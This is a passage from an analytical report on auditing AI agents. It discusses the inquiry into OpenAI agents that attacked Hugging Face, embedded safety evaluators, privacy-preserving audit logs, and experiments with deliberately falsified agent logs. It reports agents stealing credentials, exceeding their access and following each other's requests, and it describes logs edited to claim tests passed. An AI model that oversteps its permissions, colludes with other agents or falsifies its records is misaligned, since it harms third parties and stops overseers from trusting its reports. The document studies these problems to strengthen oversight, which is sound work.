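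The inquiry's narrow scope weakens the case for inside access where access should help most. METR had earlier proposed examining how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, but the inquiry covered none of these. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests so readily, but the investigators couldn't pursue this. They also couldn't experiment on the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

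OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some of the explanation of how the internal model was trained and used. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text.

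Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the short visits and the reliance on AI, and calls the result "not exactly a complete study". Other critics go further and argue that nobody should call an inquiry independent if the company can redact the report and refuse to invite the investigators back.

OpenAI said it chose its dates because a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts support the second date, but the investigators had no permission to check the first. They defend the arrangement overall. OpenAI answered their questions, supplied more data on request and gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, which they call an excellent precedent.

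The investigators also admit that concerns not mentioned in the contract affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

### What an air-crash investigator can demand

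An investigator with legal powers would face less of this pressure. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a plane crash. Its staff may enter the accident site, inspect related records and equipment, and subpoena documents and witnesses. The Board decides what to investigate and votes on the final report.

The National Transportation Safety Board needs companies' help to investigate aircraft accidents, because the manufacturer usually understands the aircraft better than anyone else. The Board lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff to an investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. Federal law also bars the Board's reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. The Board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations.

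With similar legal powers, Wijk and colleagues could have followed the agents back to May and forward past 13 July, and demanded access to the internal model. They would still have had too many transcripts to read. They also couldn't have recovered evidence that the agents or OpenAI's systems had already lost, so a continuous audit trail has an advantage there.

### Evidence that an inquiry arrives too late to protect

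OpenAI says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the message board. The company copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had deposited a checkpoint with a custodian every hour from the day the board began, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had later changed the messages that each checkpoint covered.

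The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times instead, then tested their method against twenty exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An audit trail would have recorded the time of each action as it happened.

An audit trail can also cover events that nobody yet has a reason to investigate. OpenAI later found the Medicare breach in its stored records. The breach happened about a week before the period the inquiry covered, and the inquiry's terms excluded attacks on targets other than Hugging Face. But even a perfect audit trail of the agents' actions would not have revealed that the check they feared did not exist.

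### Evaluators who are already there

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. When an incident occurred, these "embedded evaluators" would already know each company's systems and staff and wouldn't have to negotiate access.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Altman likewise promised "employee-like access". Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting or funding.

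Publication soon became a point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

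Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

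Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October Anthropic announced that it was also giving employee-like access to a team from METR. METR had less access for a review in October 2025, when it relied on written answers, interviews with key employees and internal documents that Anthropic chose to share.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that METR's six-person team can't audit a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to placing examiners inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's team would have as much to read as Anthropic's employees do, so it would have to leave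 much of it unread. The six days at OpenAI support his point, though a team that stays for months can choose more carefully what to read.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organisations. All four study AI models for safety risks, but their assignments differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
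|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
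| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

The assessors will have access that Wijk and colleagues lacked. Apollo's access includes training data and saved versions of unreleased models, so its staff can look for the origins of a behaviour in training. Transluce's staff will check how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

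The access still falls well short of an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

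OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but objects that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI's compliance with those rules was also outside the scope of the summer's inquiry.

Apollo's terms for publication are more detailed than those of the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a cut affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that something was missing.

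These rules help only if employees are willing to talk. Weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

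## The case for leaving monitoring to the operator

Companies that only use agents have trade secrets to protect, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Firm A's record of the laptop purchase contains other suppliers' quotes, the most the firm was willing to pay, and the manager's messages. Sceptics of outside monitoring would have firm A watch its own agent and answer specific questions if firm B complained.

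Few organisations argue that monitoring should be left entirely to the operator. Trade associations come closest, though they mostly object to compulsory audits and detailed rules. CCIA (2026), which represents technology and communications firms, argues in a March filing to NIST, the US standards agency, that government should define the safety outcomes it wants and leave the methods to industry. Yet CCIA also supports "comprehensive audit trails" and wants operators to log agents' reasoning and actions so that they can undo mistakes. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 filings to the same consultation and finds that trade associations generally asked for voluntary guidance.

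Some of the opposition concerns timing. In June the trade association NetChoice (2026) urged the governor of Illinois to veto a bill requiring outside audits of large AI developers, because the necessary auditing standards and certifying bodies "simply do not exist". CCIA (2026) raised practical objections to the same bill. On a Massachusetts bill, CCIA and the software industry association SIIA (2026) asked the state to study whether qualified auditors and standards were feasible before requiring audits. Illinois enacted its bill, and the law starts in January 2028, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). If someone writes the standards, complaints about their absence will lose force, but the objections about privacy, context and cost would remain.

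### What a full trace gives away

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, users' content, credentials and private records to developers or auditors who don't need them. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agent systems it examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring or traces, but only 9 clearly addressed privacy and surveillance. These counts don't describe the industry as a whole, because Shi and DiFranzo picked documents that described agents in detail and one person did most of the coding of the documents.

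An agent that works through a manager's inbox also records how quickly she replies, what she approves without reading and which mistakes she corrects. Her employer could use that record in a performance review. If an outside observer records the same traffic to check purchases, a second organisation has the information too, and she probably never agreed to either organisation having it.

Stored credentials are more immediately dangerous. Krebs on Security (2026) reports the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly's findings about installations of the agent OpenClaw that their owners had left exposed to the internet. An intruder could take every credential the agent used, along with months of private messages and files. An outside store of many firms' traces would be an even more valuable target. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice makes a related complaint in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls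 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, saying that the federal bill's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk.

But the OpenClaw owners were running the agents themselves, so keeping a trace with the operator doesn't make it safe. A small firm may also guard its logs less well than a specialist would. The sceptics' better argument is that a full copy elsewhere adds a second target without removing the first, because the operator usually keeps its own copy.

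### Context and speed

An outsider who reads "accepted 40 at $1,250" can't tell whether firm A got a bad deal, because the firm may have needed a faster model or delivery by Friday. Srikumar and Nguyen make this point about a bank's agents. A reviewer needs knowledge of banking, as well as skill with logs, to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one. Even the investigators at OpenAI, who could question staff, at first misread an agent's name.

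Outsiders may also be too slow. An agent can place an order in seconds, and an auditor who arrives a month later can't stop it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. An outside reviewer who had to request access first would probably have taken longer, though the case doesn't show that operators are quick.

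An operator can monitor its agents quickly without writing its own monitor. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring agents. It also describes Watcher, from Apollo Research, which checks a coding agent's next action before it happens. A fast filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can ask a person or block the action. Apollo Research's *Introducing Watcher* says customers can run it on their own machines, so that sensitive logs "never leave your control". This is the maker's claim, but such an arrangement would be a workable compromise for firm A. Firm B gains much less, as with any monitor that firm A controls.

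Several security practitioners think that ordinary tools would be enough. According to Inc. Russia, the technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed logs of network activity to AI monitors, partly because a model that suspects another model is watching may try to deceive the monitor. Avery Pennarun says that firms should control agents' network access on the same principles as people's, and Tailscale, the networking company he runs, sells tools for this. BSA (2026), a software trade association, similarly advises modernising traditional defences rather than replacing them.

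A network log typically records which machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged. The log could reveal an agent contacting a server it had no reason to use. In the laptop case, it would show only that firm A's server sent firm B's a few kilobytes at 3.02 pm, and encryption would hide the number of laptops.

Willison's own example also counts against trusting the operator, because he says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic monitored its own network carefully enough. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But it doesn't accept that 30-year-old security practice is enough for more capable agents, and it calls for more research on controlling them.

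### The cost of reading

Reading an agent's log can cost far more than storing it. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators at OpenAI repeatedly asked the company to let them process text faster, and their limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. They had the transcripts and some 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. Their computing bill comes to roughly $300 a transcript. That is reasonable for investigating a serious attack, but no firm would pay it to check a routine purchase. A routine transcript would be much shorter, though, so it would cost less to read.

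An operator that examines its own records closely faces similar costs. Each day, OpenAI's internal search for further incidents costs more than the entire outside inquiry. Leaving monitoring to the operator saves the cost of a second review, but the operator still has to do the first.

Checking agents as they act adds to the cost of every model call. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, could add over 20% to the cost of running the model. They also report that Anthropic has since cut the computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on the small share that looks risky. For a firm that spends $1 million a year on model calls, the extra cost falls from $230,000 to about $10,000. A monitor that has to follow a task through hundreds of steps might still cost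 more than one that checks single outputs.

Human reviewers remain expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% for burnout among staff in security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. A second team outside the firm would receive many of the same false alarms and know less about which to ignore.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring agents according to risk, with much closer attention to one that checks loan applications than to one that summarises meetings. They also cite network engineers, who may log one packet in a thousand. Such random sampling suits traffic statistics better than disputes, since it would have a 0.1% chance of recording firm A's order. A rule that kept a full record of every purchase above $10,000 would include the order.

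Small companies are most at risk from fixed requirements. Wallsten and Lam highlight a warning from ACT, a trade association for app developers, which urged NIST not to write guidance that only companies with enormous computing capacity could follow. Wallsten and Lam don't think any one company can dictate the rules yet, but they expect a published standard to become compulsory in practice because courts, insurers and government buyers would adopt it.

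### Redaction receipts

Supporters of outside records have several technical replies to the privacy objection, the simplest of which is to remove the sensitive parts. Emirdag's format for agent records does this with redaction receipts. When firm A removes a field before signing a record, it adds a receipt with the field's location, the SHA-256 hash of the original value, the policy that required the removal and the time. In a dispute, firm A can show the original value to an arbitrator, who hashes it and compares the result with the receipt. Records of payments, credit decisions and access to regulated data must each contain at least one receipt.

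Emirdag says this keeps raw personal information out of the signed records, but the fingerprint of a short value can reveal nearly as much as the value itself.

Suppose a bank's agent turns down a loan, and the bank replaces the customer's nine-digit number, 482913076, with its fingerprint. Nobody can run the hash function backwards. But there are only 10<sup>9</sup> nine-digit numbers, so anyone who obtains the record can hash all of them:

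1. Compute *H*(000000000) and compare it with the fingerprint in the record.
2. Do the same for 000000001, and so on.
3. Stop at the number whose fingerprint matches.

In published benchmarks for the password-cracking program Hashcat, a single high-end gaming graphics card computes roughly 20 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At that rate, it could try a billion possible numbers in about a twentieth of a second. Phone numbers, dates of birth and salaries are just as easy to recover from their hashes.

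The remedy is to mix in a long random secret, *s*, so that for a customer number *n* the record holds

*f* = *H*(*s* ‖ *n*)

Engineers normally combine the two more carefully, using a standard construction called HMAC. An attacker now has to guess the secret as well as the number. A secret of 128 random bits has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and the same graphics card would need about 500 billion billion years to try them. The bank can still prove its case by giving the arbitrator both *s* and *n*, and it can't pass off another customer's number as the original.

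The bank needs a different secret for each record. With a single secret, the same customer would have the same fingerprint in every record, and a reader could count her loan applications without knowing her name. An arbitrator who received the secret in one dispute could also run the billion guesses against every other record.

Emirdag's receipt has no field for a secret. An operator could keep one in its own database and hash it together with the original value, but the draft defines the fingerprint as the hash of the original value alone, so a checker that followed the draft would report a mismatch. This looks easy to fix in a later version.

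Storing fingerprints instead of whole messages raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A long negotiation is practically impossible to guess, but an instruction such as "Pay firm B $50,000" could be guessed, particularly if the agent always uses the same template. Adding a random secret to each entry would protect both.

### Deleting the secret

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Exceptions include data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. An append-only log is designed so that nobody can erase anything. Emirdag leaves the custodian to handle erasure requests but forbids it to delete any record it has admitted.

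Keyed fingerprints can avoid this problem. The bank keeps the customer's number and the secret in its own database and writes only *f* to the log. If the customer makes a valid deletion request, the bank deletes the number and the secret. The 32-byte value stays in the log, but nobody can now test it against a list of customer numbers, and every later link in the chain can still be verified.

Data protection authorities have discussed this mainly in connection with blockchains. In 2018 the French authority, the CNIL, said that it preferred keyed fingerprints and similar techniques to plain fingerprints, and that deleting the secret comes close to the effect of erasure. It did not call the two legally equivalent. In a joint paper in 2019, the Spanish authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that hashing alone often leaves people identifiable when the range of possible inputs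 is small.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. The Board discourages putting readable personal data on a chain and says a company can't excuse non-compliance by claiming that the technology makes compliance impossible. Under the draft, a company may satisfy an erasure request by anonymising what remains on the chain, which can include deleting the data held elsewhere that would identify the person. Regulators may be less lenient about a log with a single custodian than about a blockchain, because the custodian is technically able to delete a record.

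The secret also affects the custodian's legal position. In European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names removed isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A custodian could make that argument if it held only keyed fingerprints, but with plain fingerprints of customer numbers it could identify everyone in under a second.

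Deletion works only if every copy of the secret is destroyed, including backups and any copy an arbitrator kept. The rest of the record must not identify the customer either. If the bank made only one loan decision at 9.14 that morning, the time alone may identify the customer.

Deleting the secret also destroys evidence. A bank accused of discrimination would have a plausible excuse for deleting what the arbitrator needed. Having a second organisation hold the secret too would prevent this, but the customer would then depend on both to delete it.

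### Tiered access and secure rooms

Keyed fingerprints help a custodian but not an auditor, because only the auditor needs to understand the records. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each kind of reader a different view of the same record, with every view tied to the same action identifier. This keeps later explanations consistent with the event. For the laptop order, the views might look like this.

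| Reader | What the reader receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Entry count and latest fingerprint | Everything else |
| Bank | Payment instruction and the permission behind it | The negotiation |
| Firm B | Its own messages with firm A, and the order | Rival quotes and firm A's price limit |
| Auditor | The negotiation, the agent's instructions and the text of the approval box | Other purchases, and staff messages unrelated to this one |

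Someone has to choose which entries go into each view, and firm A would naturally leave out any that embarrassed it. Merkle proofs can show that the entries an auditor received are genuine, but not that they are the relevant ones. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that major findings in the Hugging Face inquiry emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. An auditor could reduce the risk by choosing entries from a full index or drawing some at random.

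A secure room lets an auditor read everything without taking it away. Courts in patent cases often use a similar arrangement for source code. The other side's expert reads the code under supervision on a computer with no internet connection, and may print only a limited number of pages. This makes copying difficult, though an auditor can still remember a detail such as a price limit. It also removes the need to store full traces outside the operator, which would give attackers a second target.

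However, the host controls the room and decides what is on the computer. Reading a large log also requires an AI model, and the investigators at OpenAI depended on their host for both the model and the computers to run it. In a smaller inquiry, investigators could bring their own model on their own hardware, which the host could wipe afterwards.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Firm A could use one to show that its agent stayed within the $50,000 limit while hiding the price, the supplier and everything else. The proof would show that the same hidden entry hashes to the fingerprint the custodian holds and has a total of no more than $50,000.

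Software turns the statement into a long list of small equations, called constraints, which can all hold only if the statement is true. The amount of computation depends heavily on how much text the proof has to hash. SHA-256 processes text in 64-byte blocks, each of which takes somewhat under 30,000 constraints in common designs. Proving speed varies widely with the hardware and method, but a million constraints a second is a convenient round figure for a fast machine.

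| Hidden data | Blocks | Constraints | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One log entry of about 500 bytes | 9 | About 250,000 | A quarter of a second |
| A transcript of a million tokens, about 4 megabytes | 62,500 | Nearly 2 billion | About half an hour |

These figures cover only the hashing. The comparison with $50,000 adds very little to them, but a more complicated question about a whole transcript could add a great deal.

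Proving that a particular model produced a particular reply is much harder, because the proof has to cover the model's arithmetic. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a run of 200 model calls one at a time would take up to 50 hours. Faster methods have appeared since, mostly for smaller models. For now, the model provider can supply a copy of the exchange as evidence with far less computation.

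Zero-knowledge proofs suit narrow questions about individual log entries, such as whether a payment exceeded a limit or whether a supplier was on an approved list. They can't answer a question that nobody can write as a calculation, such as whether the agent negotiated carelessly. A proof is also valid even if the log entry it is based on is false.

### How little an auditor needs

The sceptics' case is weak against a custodian that holds keyed fingerprints, because this arrangement reveals little beyond the timing and number of an agent's actions and costs little to run. Their case is stronger against observers who copy every prompt, because no technical measure removes the need for someone to read the content when a dispute is about it. How much that person must read is an empirical question. Shi and DiFranzo call for a way to extract the minimum evidence needed for a dispute, but don't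 measure how much that is.

A controlled trial could. Researchers would record, say, 200 runs of purchasing agents in simulated firms and plant known faults in half of them, such as an order above the limit, a missing approval or an entry that someone edited later. Auditors would then judge specific claims, for example "the agent ordered forty laptops" or "the manager saw the price before approving". The researchers would assign them at random to different levels of access:

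- headers and fingerprints only
- redacted records, with the option of asking to see particular fields
- all entries for the disputed purchase
- the full trace, read in a secure room

The firm's own staff would judge the same claims using all the information and tools they normally have. For each group, the researchers would count wrong verdicts, claims reported as undecidable, hours spent, and confidential items seen. A second test with live agents would measure how quickly each group could stop a harmful action.

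If auditors with redacted records did about as well as those with full traces, operators would have little reason to refuse outside auditors on privacy grounds. If auditors with full traces still did clearly worse than the firm's own staff, the argument about context would stand, and outside monitors would need people inside the firm to help interpret the records. The results may well differ from claim to claim. An auditor can probably check a quantity from one entry, but might need to read the whole negotiation and spend an hour with the manager to decide whether the manager understood what she approved.

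## What a record written by one party can prove

The five positions differ most over how far to trust a log that the operator wrote alone, even if nobody can change it afterwards. Two papers from autumn 2026 make this disagreement more precise. Zhao proves that such a log can't support certain claims, however securely it is sealed. Dai and colleagues deliberately falsified logs and measured who detected the falsification.

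### A claim that an auditor can check

The firm in Zhao's teaching case states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't test this as it stands, because it doesn't define approval or name a period. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things:

- the policy, including the version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
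- the rule for reaching a verdict

In the rewritten claim, the policy is version 3 of a rule called P-7, and the period is March 2026. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. The auditor needs the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. This claim is narrower than the original because it ignores emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant.

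There are three possible verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one of these emails broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such email, and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record. Zhao adapted the method from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which auditors check, before accepting a job, that the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Agreeing the rule first also stops the firm from redefining approval once it knows which emails lack a grant.

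### The March emails

Zhao invented the records for this case, and no agent ran. The auditor considers five sets of evidence.

| Evidence | Finding | Claim about March |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step but allow any recipient | No emails to judge | Undecidable |
| Email tx-19, on which all three logs agree | Complied | Still needs every other email checked |
| Email tx-23, with a click in the agent's chat window but no grant | Broke the policy | Contradicted |
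| Email tx-31, with no grant in the agent's log and an hour missing from the server's | Undecidable | Not supported |
| A fourth email at the gateway, where the agent's signed log lists three | Undecidable | Not supported |

For tx-19, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The fingerprint the gateway computed matched the one in the grant. The finding doesn't depend on the agent's own account, because two other systems recorded the same facts.

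Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the account of a user named Alvarez, but the server issued no grant for the email. This one email contradicts the claim about March, even if all the others complied. Alvarez may still have wanted to send it.

Even proof of a violation can depend on another party's record being complete. The verdict on tx-23 holds only because the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant. If the missing hour had fallen in that period, the grant might have been recorded then, and the auditor would have had to report tx-23 as undecidable too.

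For the fourth email, Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each message, so that next time it would be clear whether the agent or a person sent it.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao's central argument does not depend on cryptography. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. Now suppose it also sent a third, *c*, without a grant, and left it out of the log. The claim that every email had a valid grant is true in the first case and false in the second, but the auditor receives the same log of *a* and *b* in both.

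The verdict depends only on the records that the auditor reads. If *R*(*w*) stands for the records in history *w*, and *V* for the rule that turns records into a verdict, then

*R*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) = *R*(*w*<sub>2</sub>) implies *V*(*R*(*w*<sub>1</sub>)) = *V*(*R*(*w*<sub>2</sub>))

The auditor must therefore give the same verdict in both histories. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

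Signing and chaining the log doesn't distinguish the two histories. Its last fingerprint is *H*(*b* ‖ *H*(*a* ‖ 0000)) in both, so in both the signature is valid and the custodian's checkpoint matches. More frequent checkpoints don't help either, because they protect only logged entries and *c* was never logged.

The gateway's log would distinguish the two histories, because it would list *c* only in the second. In that history, an auditor who also had a complete log of grants could show that the claim was false. In the first history, the auditor would still need evidence that no email could have bypassed the gateway. Zhao's results give conditions that are necessary for supporting a claim but may not be sufficient.

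The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the operator's software keeps a record, nobody can tell whether the manager clicked the confirmation box or the software recorded a click that nobody made. An Internet-Draft posted to the IETF in September 2026 describes a similar problem with existing records, in which an engineer who reads a request carefully and a script that approves everything can leave the same trace. The draft's first design constraint is that readers must be able to check whether a record is complete.

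Zhao applies the method to six claims that operators commonly make. Four of them concern records of what the agent did.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Every external action is logged | The log matches an independent record in both directions | Whether an action avoided every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A valid grant covers each transmission and its details | What the approver understood |
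| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, applied to the two kinds of record above | Rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information |
| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | A checkpoint held elsewhere, plus a record that the agent doesn't write | Events that no second record covers |

Zhao advises buyers who see "tamper-proof logs" in a vendor's claims to ask which record the agent doesn't write.

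### What the proofs assume

The claim about March concerns every email, so one bad email refutes it, while support requires ruling out a bad email that nobody recorded. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

- The agent and the team running it may leave an action out of their log, but never invent one.
- Independent writers record accurately whatever passes through them, and the operator can't alter or forge their records.
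- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A record described as complete contains every event of its kind for the period.

The first assumption wouldn't hold in the laptop dispute, because firm A could gain from inventing an order for fifty. Without that assumption, claims are even harder to support, because more histories fit the same log. Refutations are also weaker, because an entry no longer proves that the action happened. In practice, though, an entry that harms its writer is still fairly good evidence. If firm A's own log reads "40 at $1,250", firm B has little reason to suspect that firm A invented it.

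The second assumption depends on who the independent writer is. The server and the gateway in Zhao's case belong to the firm, so a counterparty could reasonably object that they are not independent. The third assumption fails whenever someone steals a password, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

People who design sealed logs, including Bindschaedler and colleagues, mostly accept that a seal doesn't show that a log is complete. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper by Nian, Yuan and colleagues that Zhao builds on, grades the integrity of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A log at the top level could still lack *c*.

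Even records from outside parties can be incomplete, since a public log may return only some of the receipts it holds. Figuera lists three remedies. The log can sign a statement that its search results are complete, the owner can download the whole log and search it, or services can send each receipt to several logs so that no single log can withhold it. None of these helps if the service never wrote a receipt.

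The disagreement is about how often a sealed log misleads, and whether an outsider can detect this at a reasonable cost.

### Harnesses that lied on purpose

Dai and colleagues tested five harnesses for coding agents: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Each harness attempted fourteen software repairs twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, making 140 runs per model. Eight of the tasks recreated faults from real production incidents using invented data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. In November 2026 the researchers added 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

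Each harness kept its own log. Separate software kept a ledger (the researchers' term) that combined the relay's record of model traffic with a list of every program started and every file changed.

The team had searched sixteen frameworks, including all five harnesses, for a record an outsider could check and found none. When the researchers graded each framework's main session record on a stricter scale, fourteen had either no durable record or one that the software rewrites or deletes in normal use. Language models produced these verdicts from the source code. In the original search, the two vendors' models disagreed about one framework, aider, and people who re-judged that case decided it kept no record an outsider could check. Two people also re-judged 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 (79%). This was just below the 80% target, so the researchers base no conclusions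 on those properties.

For the first test, the team gave aider a hash chain over its own log and then made it falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, which claimed that every software test had passed. The chain still verified on all 28 logs, but comparing them with the ledger exposed every falsification.

The ledger's result is more informative than the chain's, which was predictable. But this was the ledger's easiest test, because the researchers knew exactly what they had falsified.

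### Whether a careful reader can tell

An experienced reader might notice inconsistencies in a log, which would make a second record less important. Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. Three models and a panel of people then judged the originals and the copies separately.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
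| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

These rates apply to fairly careful alterations, and cruder ones would be easier to detect. The researchers kept refining the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked out the altered one only 57.5% of the time.

The false alarms matter more when tampering is rare. Suppose someone has altered 10 logs out of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 5 of them along with about 51 unaltered logs, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. Gemini would flag 8 or 9 of the altered logs but also more than 400 unaltered ones.

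When the harness falsified logs as it ran, neither model could reliably tell a log with a missing reply from an honest one, as one would expect from Zhao's argument. Asked whether each log was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones.

The added paragraph was easier to spot. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 logs that contained it, and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

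Logs are still useful to a reader who has reason to trust them. The three models correctly identified the software fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs when they had the log, but in at most 17% when they had only the finished code.

But the models overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. The researchers had each model quote the passages it relied on and mark which ones were based on something other than the agent's own words. They then checked the source of each passage mechanically.

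| Reader | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% |

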